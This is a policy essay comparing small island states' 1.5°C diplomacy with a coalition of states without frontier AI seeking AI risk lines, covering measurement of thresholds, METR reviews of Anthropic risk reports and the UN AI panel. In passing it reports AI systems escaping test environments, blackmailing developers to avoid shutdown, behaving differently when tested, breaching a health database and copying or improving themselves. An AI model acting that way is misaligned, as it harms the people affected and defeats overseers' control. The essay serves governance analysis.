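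More countries joined the statement after its publication. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), a Turkish-language report, counted 26 by 25 September, including France, which joined two days after publication. The United Kingdom, Italy and Poland had still not joined. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) fairly described the leaders as urging binding safety measures, but the statement itself is not binding, as Perspektif points out. The Paris Declaration of November, also known as the Paris Call, represented the LDCs slightly better and the islands worse. Of the nine countries on Government.nl's list, Sierra Leone is an LDC and none belongs to AOSIS.

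The countries most exposed to climate change were the first to demand the 1.5°C limit, and rich European governments joined them later, whereas rich governments wrote the AI text and are now looking for poorer ones to support it. This gives the AI group better diplomats and more money than the islands ever had. But an American or Chinese official can more easily dismiss its position as a complaint from countries that lost the AI race, a charge nobody could have made against Kiribati.

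### The summit in Barbados

Two months later, on 23 November 2026, Barbados, an AOSIS member, and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Nation News' *Barbados to host international AI safety summit* (2026) had announced it only three weeks earlier. The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, had experience of this kind of diplomacy from the Bridgetown Initiative, a campaign she started in 2022 to change how international lenders treat countries exposed to climate disasters.

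At the close, Guterres told reporters that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" and that governments were too often "playing catch-up" (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). She also said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

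The summit's formal product was the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Despite its name, the part Xinhua describes is about development, and urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Xinhua reports no specific limit on what developers may build.

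Bridgetown is the best sign so far that the two groups could join. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Betzold and colleagues describe how a broad agenda gives coalition members more to disagree about, but also more to trade. If Norway cares most about a strict AI risk line and Kenya cares most about computing power, each can support the other's demand while giving up little. The G77 has held together for decades partly through such trades, although its members agree on much less than the islands do.

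An alliance based on this kind of trade is less stable than one based on a shared fear. The United States could offer Kenya the chips directly, and Kenya would then have less reason to support Norway. Tuvalu would have been harder to buy off, because its main worry was warming itself.

AOSIS still works mainly on climate change, and neither it nor the LDC group signed the Finnish and Norwegian statement or the Paris Declaration as a bloc. If either group has a common position on catastrophic AI risk, it has attracted little notice, whereas the slogan "1.5 to stay alive" was famous within a year of AOSIS first calling for that limit. But AOSIS was already 18 years old when it made that call, and most governments have been talking about frontier AI for only three or four years.

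### What made the islands' case a moral one

In *Small island developing states and international climate change negotiations* (2014), Inés Águeda Corneloup and Arthur Mol studied how small islands used their position before the Copenhagen summit. The islands lacked structural power, which comes from material resources such as money, so Corneloup and Mol looked for influence in the islands' strategies. They call what they found the power of moral "leadership" in their subtitle. The quotation marks are a reasonable caution, because the largest emitters did not follow the islands in Copenhagen.

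Moral leadership also works by example. Climate Home News' *Small islands lead charge on Paris Agreement approval* found that 14 of the first 16 countries to ratify the Paris Agreement belonged to AOSIS. They had very few emissions to cut, so ratifying required little of them. States without frontier AI have less chance to lead in this way, because a promise not to build a frontier model sets no example when the country can't build one anyway. Such a country could still lead by being the first to publish reports of its own AI incidents.

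The islands had three arguments that most people found hard to answer: they had done almost nothing to cause climate change, it was already hurting them, and some of them might cease to exist as countries. Each argument applies differently to AI.

Innocence is the part of the islands' moral claim that states without frontier AI could most easily adopt. Nearly every country could say after an AI catastrophe that it had not built the system, so innocence would not set any of them apart. Germany is about as innocent as Haiti on AI, whereas on climate the islands could contrast themselves with rich countries that had been burning coal for two centuries, and even with most other developing countries.

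Some of the countries asking for limits are more involved in the AI industry than they look. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, addressed the countries in AI's supply chains as well as those where developers work when he called for red lines in September 2026. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that every producer of the most advanced chips needs, and Norway's state oil fund owns large stakes in Nvidia and Microsoft. Kenyans label data for AI companies, but the civil society networks would reasonably object to blaming poorly paid workers for the industry that employs them.

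The islands' argument from visible harm is hard to apply to AI. By 2009 an island leader could point to salt in the wells and graves that the sea had washed away. No AI catastrophe has happened, and people disagree about whether one will. No Barbadian editor would run a headline questioning whether hurricanes are coming, but the day after the Bridgetown summit the website of a local newspaper, Barbados Today, ran a commentary titled *Do they really think Skynet is coming?* (2026), a reference to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

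The AI harms that people in poor countries can already see, such as surveillance, lost jobs and bad automated decisions, differ from catastrophic risk. The Elders, a group of former leaders that Mary Robinson once chaired, describe catastrophic biological, chemical and nuclear risks in the same appeal as mass surveillance and the drain on water in drought-stricken areas. Combining them may win support, since familiar harms can draw people to a cause that also includes catastrophic risk. It may also let governments avoid the catastrophic risks by regulating facial recognition and claiming to have dealt with AI.

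National survival is the hardest of the islands' arguments to apply to states without frontier AI. Even among the islands, it was strictly true only of some. Tuvalu, Kiribati and the Maldives consist entirely of low-lying land, while Belize and Cuba would suffer serious coastal damage but could probably adapt. The less threatened states supported the atolls with their votes and adopted the atolls' survival as a common cause.

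An AI catastrophe would not necessarily be worse for countries without frontier AI. A swarm of AI agents that attacked power grids, banks and hospitals would probably do the most damage where computers run everything, which includes the United States and China. An engineered disease could harm small islands either more or less than other places. In 1918, influenza reached Western Samoa on a ship from New Zealand and killed about a fifth of the people, but nearby American Samoa closed its port and had no deaths. An island can keep a disease out more easily than a place with land borders can. If the disease gets in, though, a small island could suffer more because it has few doctors and may depend on ships for food and medicine.

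Equal danger from AI weakens the moral contrast between the countries that build it and the countries it could harm. It also gives the builders a selfish reason to agree to limits. The major emitters largely lacked such a reason on 1.5°C, because half a degree of warming threatens no rich country's existence. States without frontier AI might therefore do better to appeal to shared danger than to pity. But if the American and Chinese governments already see the danger to their own people and still go ahead with development, an appeal from a state such as Barbados may have little effect.

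### Risk without consent

Outsiders could also object to how the decision to build frontier AI is made, whether or not they would suffer more than the builders. Building a frontier model exposes people all over the world to some chance of catastrophe, and most of them never agreed to it and can't vote out the politicians responsible. Americans at least elect the government that decides what American companies may do, and they share more of the profits. This objection stands even if the risk turns out to be small and no disaster comes.

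Türk made a version of this moral claim to the UN Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026. He said that advanced AI could threaten the existence of humanity and that "a handful of men have almost unlimited power over AI", naming OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He also said that a system is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. But he asked the countries that host AI development or supply it to set the red lines, in effect to restrain themselves, and he planned to approach the companies directly. Countries outside the supply chain would be protected by these red lines but would have no say in them.

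Pacific islanders have lived with the dangers of a technology they did not control. Between 1946 and 1958, the United States exploded 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, which it then administered. Tony de Brum, who later led the High Ambition Coalition, saw the largest explosion at age nine. Islanders petitioned the UN in 1954 to stop the tests, but the tests continued for another four years.

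Richer neighbours got further with the same complaint. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop France's atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The court issued an interim order telling France to avoid dropping fallout on either country, without first deciding whether the fallout had hurt anyone. France ignored the order and tested again in 1973 and 1974. It then announced that it would move its tests underground, and the court closed the case.

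Australia's experience with AI in 2026 was much less serious but raises a similar question. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the OpenAI agent's breach of the health database on 23 September, two days after he signed the Finnish and Norwegian statement. Australians had no say in how OpenAI built or supervised the agent, but they were exposed to its mistakes.

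Albanese could also announce the breach at a press conference in New York and expect worldwide coverage. A government whose digital regulator has three employees might not have noticed the intrusion. If such incidents are happening in small states, they will probably be the last to appear in statistics, which is a practical reason for the shared incident reports that Guterres and the Finnish and Norwegian group want.

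The principle that nobody may impose a grave risk without consent is too strong if taken literally. Every airliner that crosses a foreign city imposes a small risk on the people below, and a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses imposes one on everybody. If each person or state could forbid such risks, hardly anyone could do anything. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a more practical test, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. People who live under flight paths can usually fly too, and the law protects them if a plane crashes.

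Frontier AI does not obviously pass Hansson's test. Poor countries get some of the benefits, but they have no agreed share of them, no promise of compensation after a disaster and hardly any influence on the rules. The South Centre's priorities of fair benefits and a part in setting safety standards would help with two of these problems, so its development agenda has more to do with the ethics of risk than it first appears.

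Defenders of rapid development can reasonably reply that people in states without frontier AI may want the technology. A minister who needs cyclone warnings would not welcome a foreign campaign to delay the model that provides them. A government may also represent its citizens poorly, and some of them might gladly accept a small chance of disaster in exchange for a cure or a job. Stopping development on their behalf would also mean deciding for them.

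As an invented example, suppose the newest AI models expose an island country of one million people to a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster that would kill a tenth of them. That risk amounts to an average of 100 deaths a year. If the same models also save 150 lives a year through better diagnoses and storm warnings, the country comes out 50 lives a year ahead on average, and its government is right to want access.

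But AI that is two years old might save 140 of those 150 lives with only a tenth of the risk, or 10 deaths a year on average. A rule that kept everyone to the older models would then save the country a net 130 lives a year, compared with 50 from the newest. The newest models would have to save more than 230 lives a year to be worth the extra risk. So a country can consistently want both AI's benefits and a limit on the frontier if most of the benefits come from models that already exist. If the next generation of models would cure diseases that this one can't, the country could be better off without the limit.

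The average also doesn't show how much worse a single disaster can be for a small country than deaths spread over many years. A hundred deaths every year are a tragedy that a nation of a million can survive. A single disaster that kills 100,000 people might destroy its government and economy, and many of the survivors might leave. A large country can recover from losing a city, so its leaders may accept a gamble that a small country's leaders would refuse, even if both agree on the figures. This is probably as close as most states without frontier AI can come to the atolls' argument about survival.

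These states could ask for a say without asking for a veto, as Balakrishnan does in demanding that every state have a meaningful stake. That might mean seats on a body that sets capability thresholds, a right to see safety test results, and compensation from developers whose systems cause harm abroad. The builders could refuse all three, but they would find it hard to justify withholding even the test results from people who bear the risk.

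### Signs of a coalition

Signatures from AOSIS members and LDCs on the Finnish and Norwegian statement would be a weak start, because signing is easy. A common text would mean more, especially if the Caribbean states, the Pacific islands or the LDC group used it to name a particular AI risk line and sent one person to argue for it. The next Global Dialogue, in New York in 2027, would be an obvious place to try. If the group also had coordinators for different subjects and kept to its text after the first week, it would work much as AOSIS does.

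The Bridgetown process will soon need a new leader. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, about eleven months before his target date for a global framework, and his successor may have other priorities. Mottley could take over the campaign, as de Brum took over the ministers' meetings that Norway and the European Commission had begun. It would help if she persuaded countries with less interest in hosting data centres to speak first, the way Samoa let Tuvalu speak.

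States without frontier AI would show their unity most convincingly by giving something up for it. The United States and China both want other countries to use their AI, and either could offer a wavering member of the coalition cheap chips or a free model in return for dropping its demand for a limit. If several governments turned down such an offer and gave safety as the reason, the builders of frontier AI would have to take their unity seriously. If they accepted, and their joint statements still asked only for investment and training, they would be acting as customers, who can get better terms but seldom ask the seller to stop making the product.

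## Whether an AI risk line can be as definite as a temperature

A united coalition still needs something definite to ask for. The islands asked for 1.5°C, and any delegate could check whether a draft still included that figure. States without frontier AI have no such figure, and many researchers doubt that anyone could define one that tracked the danger well.

### What the number did for the islands

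The islands' demand was short enough to fit on a badge and needed no translation. People could also check whether the limit had been passed. NASA, the British Met Office, Europe's Copernicus service and several other groups each calculate the global temperature, and their results usually differ by little more than a tenth of a degree. A government that distrusts American figures can use European or Japanese ones.

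Scientists could also convert the number into emissions. The warming from carbon dioxide depends mainly on the total amount people have emitted, and hardly at all on when they emitted it. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes. A temperature limit therefore implies a carbon budget, the amount people can still emit before warming reaches the limit.

The IPCC gave a budget of 500 billion tonnes of CO2 from the start of 2020 for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, and 1,350 billion tonnes for the same chance of staying below 2°C. At 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes, it would take about 1,110 billion tonnes of CO2 to add half a degree. The difference between the two budgets is only 850 billion tonnes because methane and other gases cause part of the extra warming.

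People were emitting about 40 billion tonnes a year, so at that rate the smaller budget would last 12.5 years and the larger one almost 34. If emissions fell in a straight line to zero, they would average 20 billion tonnes a year and each budget would last twice as long. The world would then have to reach zero by 2045 for 1.5°C and by about 2087 for 2°C. A negotiator could work this out by hand and compare the dates with a major emitter's plan.

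A temperature limit does not convert to a single carbon budget, because the budget depends on how sure people want to be of staying within the limit. The table gives the IPCC's 2021 figures in billions of tonnes of CO2.

| Chance of staying below the limit | Budget for 1.5°C | Budget for 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 300 | 900 |
| 67% | 400 | 1,150 |
| 50% | 500 | 1,350 |
| 33% | 650 | 1,700 |
| 17% | 900 | 2,300 |

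A budget of 900 billion tonnes appears in both columns because it gives a high chance of staying within 2°C but a low chance of staying within 1.5°C. Article 2 of the Paris Agreement doesn't mention odds, so governments agreed on a temperature but not on how much risk of exceeding it they would accept.

The budgets also change as the science changes. In November 2025 the Global Carbon Project, an international group of researchers, put the budget for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C at 170 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, or about four years of emissions. Six years of emissions would have reduced the original 500 billion to roughly 255 billion, so the rest of the drop comes from revised estimates. Emissions during 2026 have probably reduced the remaining budget to about 130 billion.

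An AI risk line wouldn't have to be perfectly exact to be as definite as the 1.5°C limit, but outsiders would need to be able to tell roughly how close a developer was to crossing the line and what the developer would have to do to avoid that.

### How politics and research made the number

Climate damage grows as the temperature rises, and some of it may come abruptly, at temperatures that scientists can't predict precisely. No known physical threshold lies at exactly 1.5°C or 2°C, so somebody has to decide how much damage is too much. In a 1990 study that helped to spread the 2°C figure, the Stockholm Environment Institute also offered a stricter limit of 1°C, above which it expected rapid and unpredictable damage to ecosystems, but politicians took up 2°C.

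The expert review that governments ordered in Cancún came closest to a scientific test of the 2°C limit. It included a series of sessions between June 2013 and February 2015, called the structured expert dialogue, which Andreas Fischlin, a Swiss ecologist, and Zou Ji, a Chinese economist, ran. Experts presented research, much of it from the IPCC's latest assessment, and government delegates questioned them. Island delegates could ask on the record what another half degree would do to their countries. The final report drew on the views of 70 scientists, according to Webster.

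Fischlin and Zou reported in 2015 that it was inadequate to treat 2°C as a "guardrail" below which any warming is safe. They preferred to see it as a "defence line", an upper limit for governments to defend strictly, and said less warming would be better. They wrote that the science on the 1.5°C limit was less robust, but that governments should still push the line as low as possible. This recommendation was a judgment about caution, which the evidence supported but could not prove.

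They had little research on 1.5°C to use. In 2014, the IPCC noted that only a limited number of studies had explored ways to bring warming back below 1.5°C by 2100. For its 2018 report, which governments requested in Paris, it could draw on 90 such scenarios.

Béatrice Cointe and Hélène Guillemot, who study the history of climate science, argue in *A history of the 1.5°C target* (2023) that politics and research together shaped the target. The sequence of events supports this. AOSIS commissioned a study of 2°C of warming, was unhappy with the findings and asked for a lower limit. Diplomats put that limit into a treaty when modellers had barely examined it, and the modellers then worked out what meeting it would require.

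States without frontier AI don't have to wait for scientists to discover the exact point at which AI becomes dangerous, just as the small island states didn't wait for scientists to find that point for warming. But the islands chose a point on an existing scale. Thermometers had been measuring temperature for more than two centuries, and no comparable instrument measures the danger of an AI model.

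### The specification problem

AI's closest equivalent to a tonne of carbon is the computing power used in training, which the European Union uses to set its legal threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A company can count operations as exactly as a power station can count tonnes of coal. But a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2030 will cause about as much warming as one emitted in 2020, while the same amount of computing produces a better model every year. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the performance of a 10<sup>25</sup>-operation model 32 months later with a sixteenth of the operations, far below the legal threshold.

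A line defined by capability would avoid this but has its own difficulty. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that does AI research. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the others came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

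The researchers were split on whether red lines would help, and even supporters saw problems. Field and colleagues call the main one the specification problem. A phrase such as "autonomous self-improvement" describes what people fear, but nobody knows how to measure it. A score on a particular test is easy to measure, but harmless models could reach it and some dangerous ones might not. A forecasting researcher told the team, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk.

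The researchers also worried about timing. One expected that a line drawn too early would hold back useful work and that one drawn too late would be useless. Another predicted that any fixed threshold would look "pretty silly" in hindsight. A former employee of a frontier company was more positive, comparing a red line to "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule at least still applies when a company has a good argument for an exception.

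The sample was small and not random, and the people who declined may have thought differently. The interviewers also defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response", which is looser than a prohibition. Still, most of the group took the danger seriously, so their doubts about red lines are harder to attribute to complacency.

The same problem arises in the more familiar field of biological weapons. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, note that safety frameworks often refer to "meaningful uplift", the extra help a model gives to someone making a weapon. They find that the phrase identifies the right concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

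An invented example shows why an AI risk line is hard to express in numbers. Suppose that 5 out of 100 biology graduates could complete a dangerous procedure with a search engine, and 10 out of 100 could do so with a model. The model has doubled the success rate, or raised it by five percentage points, and either could count as meaningful. On average, the model would lead to one extra success if 20 people in the world ever tried, and to 100 if 2,000 did. A laboratory trial can estimate the success rates, but nobody knows how many people would try.

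The experts at the workshop also doubted benchmarks, the standard tests. They thought benchmarks could indicate that a capability exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Comparison with a world without AI is becoming harder too, because attackers already use AI in ways that nobody records.

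Governments could define the line by the size of the disaster instead. California's SB 53 sets it at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, as Jackson and colleagues report. Anthropic's original 2023 policy used thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The two definitions differ at least twentyfold on deaths and at least a hundredfold on damage. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objects that nobody has rigorously justified such figures, and that a company could argue for a higher one to put its own system in a safer class. She also asks who has the authority to set them.

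A threshold for catastrophe that seems neutral in Washington could exclude the worst disaster in a small island state's history. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people, so a disaster that killed a thousand of them would be a national catastrophe, but it might not meet a definition that starts at "thousands" of deaths. Damage of $200 billion is more than the annual output of any AOSIS member except Singapore. Small states could ask for a definition based on the share of a country's population killed or economy destroyed, which would be just as exact.

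Other experts are more hopeful about red lines. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 experts on 27 safety measures. One was a clear limit, set by a third party, that would immediately halt a model's development or release if crossed. Between 51% and 78% agreed that it would reduce risk, depending on the type of risk, and 97% considered it technically feasible. But the survey assumed that the law would require each measure and that competent regulators would oversee it. These assumptions leave out much of what worried the interviewed researchers, one of whom called verification "a nightmare".

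Incident reporting had more support in the same survey, with 70% to 91% agreement. Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed also preferred compulsory reporting to fixed limits, especially for progress in automating AI research and for models companies use only internally. This demand has an advantage for a coalition, which can fairly easily check whether a company published a report on time, while meaningful uplift from a model is hard to establish.

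### What outside reviewers could establish in 2026

The best evidence on how well anyone can measure these risks comes from Anthropic, because it publishes more about them than most companies do. It also lets METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, review its conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates risks mostly in words. It describes a severe hidden fault in the models' aims as "very unlikely" and the expected harm from the faults Anthropic knows about as "low". The report also includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, the company's own model.

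According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, the company raised its rating for the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence because the models had become too good for its best task-based tests to measure. Similarly, a thermometer that stopped at 1.4°C could not show whether warming had reached 1.5°C.

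In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July. But they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples the company had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

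Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had much better access for another study, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but the result was no more definite. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold".

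Reviewers who had seen the confidential data therefore couldn't be certain which side of the line the models were on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the company's own researchers were very unsure too. Readers can't settle the matter themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

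The company's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. This is a serious difficulty for any AI risk line because, unlike temperature data, details of how AI speeds up research might bring the danger closer if published. Secrecy also protects a company's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell how much of a redaction serves each purpose.

An earlier case shows why outside checks are still worth having. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report and found that the company had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence had appeared since. Anthropic then planned to change the report. The error was small, and the company might never have noticed it without an outside reviewer.

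### The UN's scientific panel and the IPCC

Most governments can't send reviewers into Anthropic, so they will depend on someone else to interpret the evidence. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for this purpose in August 2025, through resolution 79/325. According to Fudan University, the panel's job is to turn scattered research into a shared factual basis for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations says the panel has 40 members from every region, who serve in a personal capacity, independently of governments and companies. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

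The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) produced a preliminary report within months, in time for the Dialogue's first meeting in July. The panel covered seven subjects and warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, as IISD reported. In September it published a short brief on AI agents that covered the July attack on Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Its next annual report is due before the Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Canadian institute founded by the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio.

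The IPCC is much larger and slower. Governments founded it in 1988 and are its members, hundreds of scientists write each assessment, and a full cycle takes five to seven years. Governments approve its summaries line by line, which tends to make them cautious but also makes the findings difficult for governments to disown. The AI panel doesn't need such approval. It could describe an incident from July by September, which the IPCC could never have done, but a government that dislikes the description has not agreed to any of it.

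The IPCC is not supposed to tell governments what to do, and it has never recommended a temperature limit. The resolution that created the AI panel likewise asks it for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. States without frontier AI therefore shouldn't expect the panel to draw a line for them. They could ask it what would happen on either side of a particular line, as governments asked the IPCC about 1.5°C, or they could commission their own study first, as AOSIS did from the Potsdam Institute.

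The panel is meant to synthesise existing research, but AI companies hold much of the best evidence on frontier AI. This makes its job harder than the IPCC's in one important way, since most climate research is public and emitters don't own the atmosphere's temperature record. The co-chairs described their report as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries where nobody develops AI, but a baseline built from public research may be well behind what the companies know.

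### When groups know where the danger starts

Experiments suggest that uncertainty about a threshold can do more than make negotiations awkward. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had 400 students in Germany play a game for real money in groups of ten. Each player could put up to 20 chips into a common pool. The first ten cost 10 cents each and the next ten €1 each, and each chip contributed paid every member of the group 5 cents. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. Players could propose a group target and pledge an amount beforehand, but the pledges were not binding.

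In some groups the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 each. If the other nine had put in 135, the last player could spend €6 on 15 chips and avoid losing €15. Almost all of these groups avoided the catastrophe. Groups did nearly as well when they knew the threshold but not the exact size of the loss.

In other groups, the players knew only that the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every number equally likely. Within that range, each additional €1 chip reduced the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. This reduction was worth 15 cents to the buyer, on top of the usual 5 cents, and the ten players together gained €2 from each chip. The group should therefore have bought every chip it could, but each player did better by leaving the purchase to someone else. Contributions collapsed, and nearly all of these groups suffered the catastrophe. The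 players still proposed ambitious targets, then pledged less than the targets required and contributed less than they had pledged. Governments did something similar in Paris when they adopted a temperature limit that their national plans did not meet.

Barrett and Dannenberg then tested how much uncertainty a group could tolerate, in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014). Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range of possible tipping points was below a certain width, but almost never did when it was wider.

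The payments in the first game show where such a line comes from. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, the last chip needed for complete safety saves its buyer €1.50 on average, more than it costs. If the threshold lies between 135 and 165, the same chip saves only 50 cents, less than it costs. The chip stops being worth its price when the range is about 16 chips wide. A modest improvement in knowledge of the threshold can therefore change the outcome completely if it narrows the range past that width, but may have no effect otherwise.

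The threshold in these games is the point where disaster happens, while 1.5°C is a limit that governments chose. Governments can agree on an exact limit without knowing where the disaster threshold is, which helps to explain why the 1.5°C limit did not produce enough emissions cuts. An AI risk line would have the same problem. Nobody knows at what capability a catastrophe becomes possible, and estimates span a far wider range than the possible thresholds did in the games where students cooperated. On this evidence, governments might agree on an AI risk line fairly easily and then fail to keep to it.

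But the students played in groups of ten, and two countries build nearly all frontier AI. If two players had shared the same total stakes in the uncertain game, each would have received €1 of the €2 gain from a chip, exactly what the chip cost. Two builders may therefore cooperate under uncertainty that would keep ten from cooperating. The game also leaves out rivalry. A student who contributed didn't have to fear that another would use the advantage against him.

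### Lines that need no number

Some of the strictest limits in international law are not numerical. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a rule allowing some poison gas in war would raise questions about how much and where, while a rule of no gas is simple. Jackson and colleagues point out that the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines treat some risks as intolerable in any amount. On this reasoning, states without frontier AI should ask for prohibitions on conduct instead of seeking a numerical limit like 1.5°C.

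Nuclear testing supports the argument, because an exact limit was less useful than a plain prohibition while nobody could measure explosions reliably. The treaty of 1963 banned tests in the air, under water and in space, and other countries could usually detect a violation from its fallout. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. They then argued for years over whether Soviet tests had exceeded the limit, because the strength of the shock waves depended partly on the rock at the test site. The limit took effect only in 1990, after the two sides had agreed on better ways to measure explosions.

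The United States and China have already accepted one definite line for AI. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is clear without defining a capability or choosing a test score, but it includes no way to verify that either country complies.

Bans on conduct still depend on someone being able to detect the conduct. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no numerical limit and no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, and although its ban is absolute, they need definitions and measurable limits to check compliance. For example, a country may keep no more than one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research and other permitted purposes.

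The AI conduct that people most fear is also harder to define than a gas attack. One proposed red line would forbid AI from copying or improving itself without explicit human approval. Copying is fairly clear, but improvement is not, because even routine software tools that make code run faster could count, as one of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed pointed out. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a critic's point that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic, the company that makes it. People there supervise the work, so Anthropic could say that they approve of it. A stricter reader could say that the system is already improving its successor and that general supervision isn't explicit approval.

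A coalition could use both sorts of line. Jackson and colleagues describe related research that combines absolute guarantees against certain events with probability estimates for other risks. States without frontier AI might ask for a ban on giving AI control of nuclear weapons, as well as capability thresholds on biological weapons. Only the thresholds would require measuring capability. The ban would be simple enough for a slogan, though it would not cover every danger, just as the islands' slogan didn't cover every danger from warming.

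### How to test whether a line is definite enough

Kasirzadeh distinguishes between a reliable measurement, which gives different people the same result, and a valid one, which reflects what they meant to measure. Governments could test the reliability of an AI risk line now by giving the same ten models to several teams, including some from countries without frontier AI, and asking each team separately which models had crossed it. If the teams agreed on nine of the ten, the line would be clear enough for a treaty. If they disagreed widely even about models that were already a year old, better wording could not fix the line.

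Validity would take longer to establish. Researchers would need trials in which people attempted harmless versions of dangerous tasks with different models, to see whether models above the line helped more than models below it. They would have to repeat the trials as models changed. The result would still depend on guesses about how many attackers there are, but carbon budgets also depend on estimates, and governments found them useful.

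A line on conduct should be judged by whether outsiders can catch violations. Developers could let inspectors stage a few forbidden acts, such as an AI agent copying itself to another company's computers, without warning the people who monitor the systems. If the monitors missed most of these acts, a state that had dropped other demands in exchange for the line would have made a bad deal.
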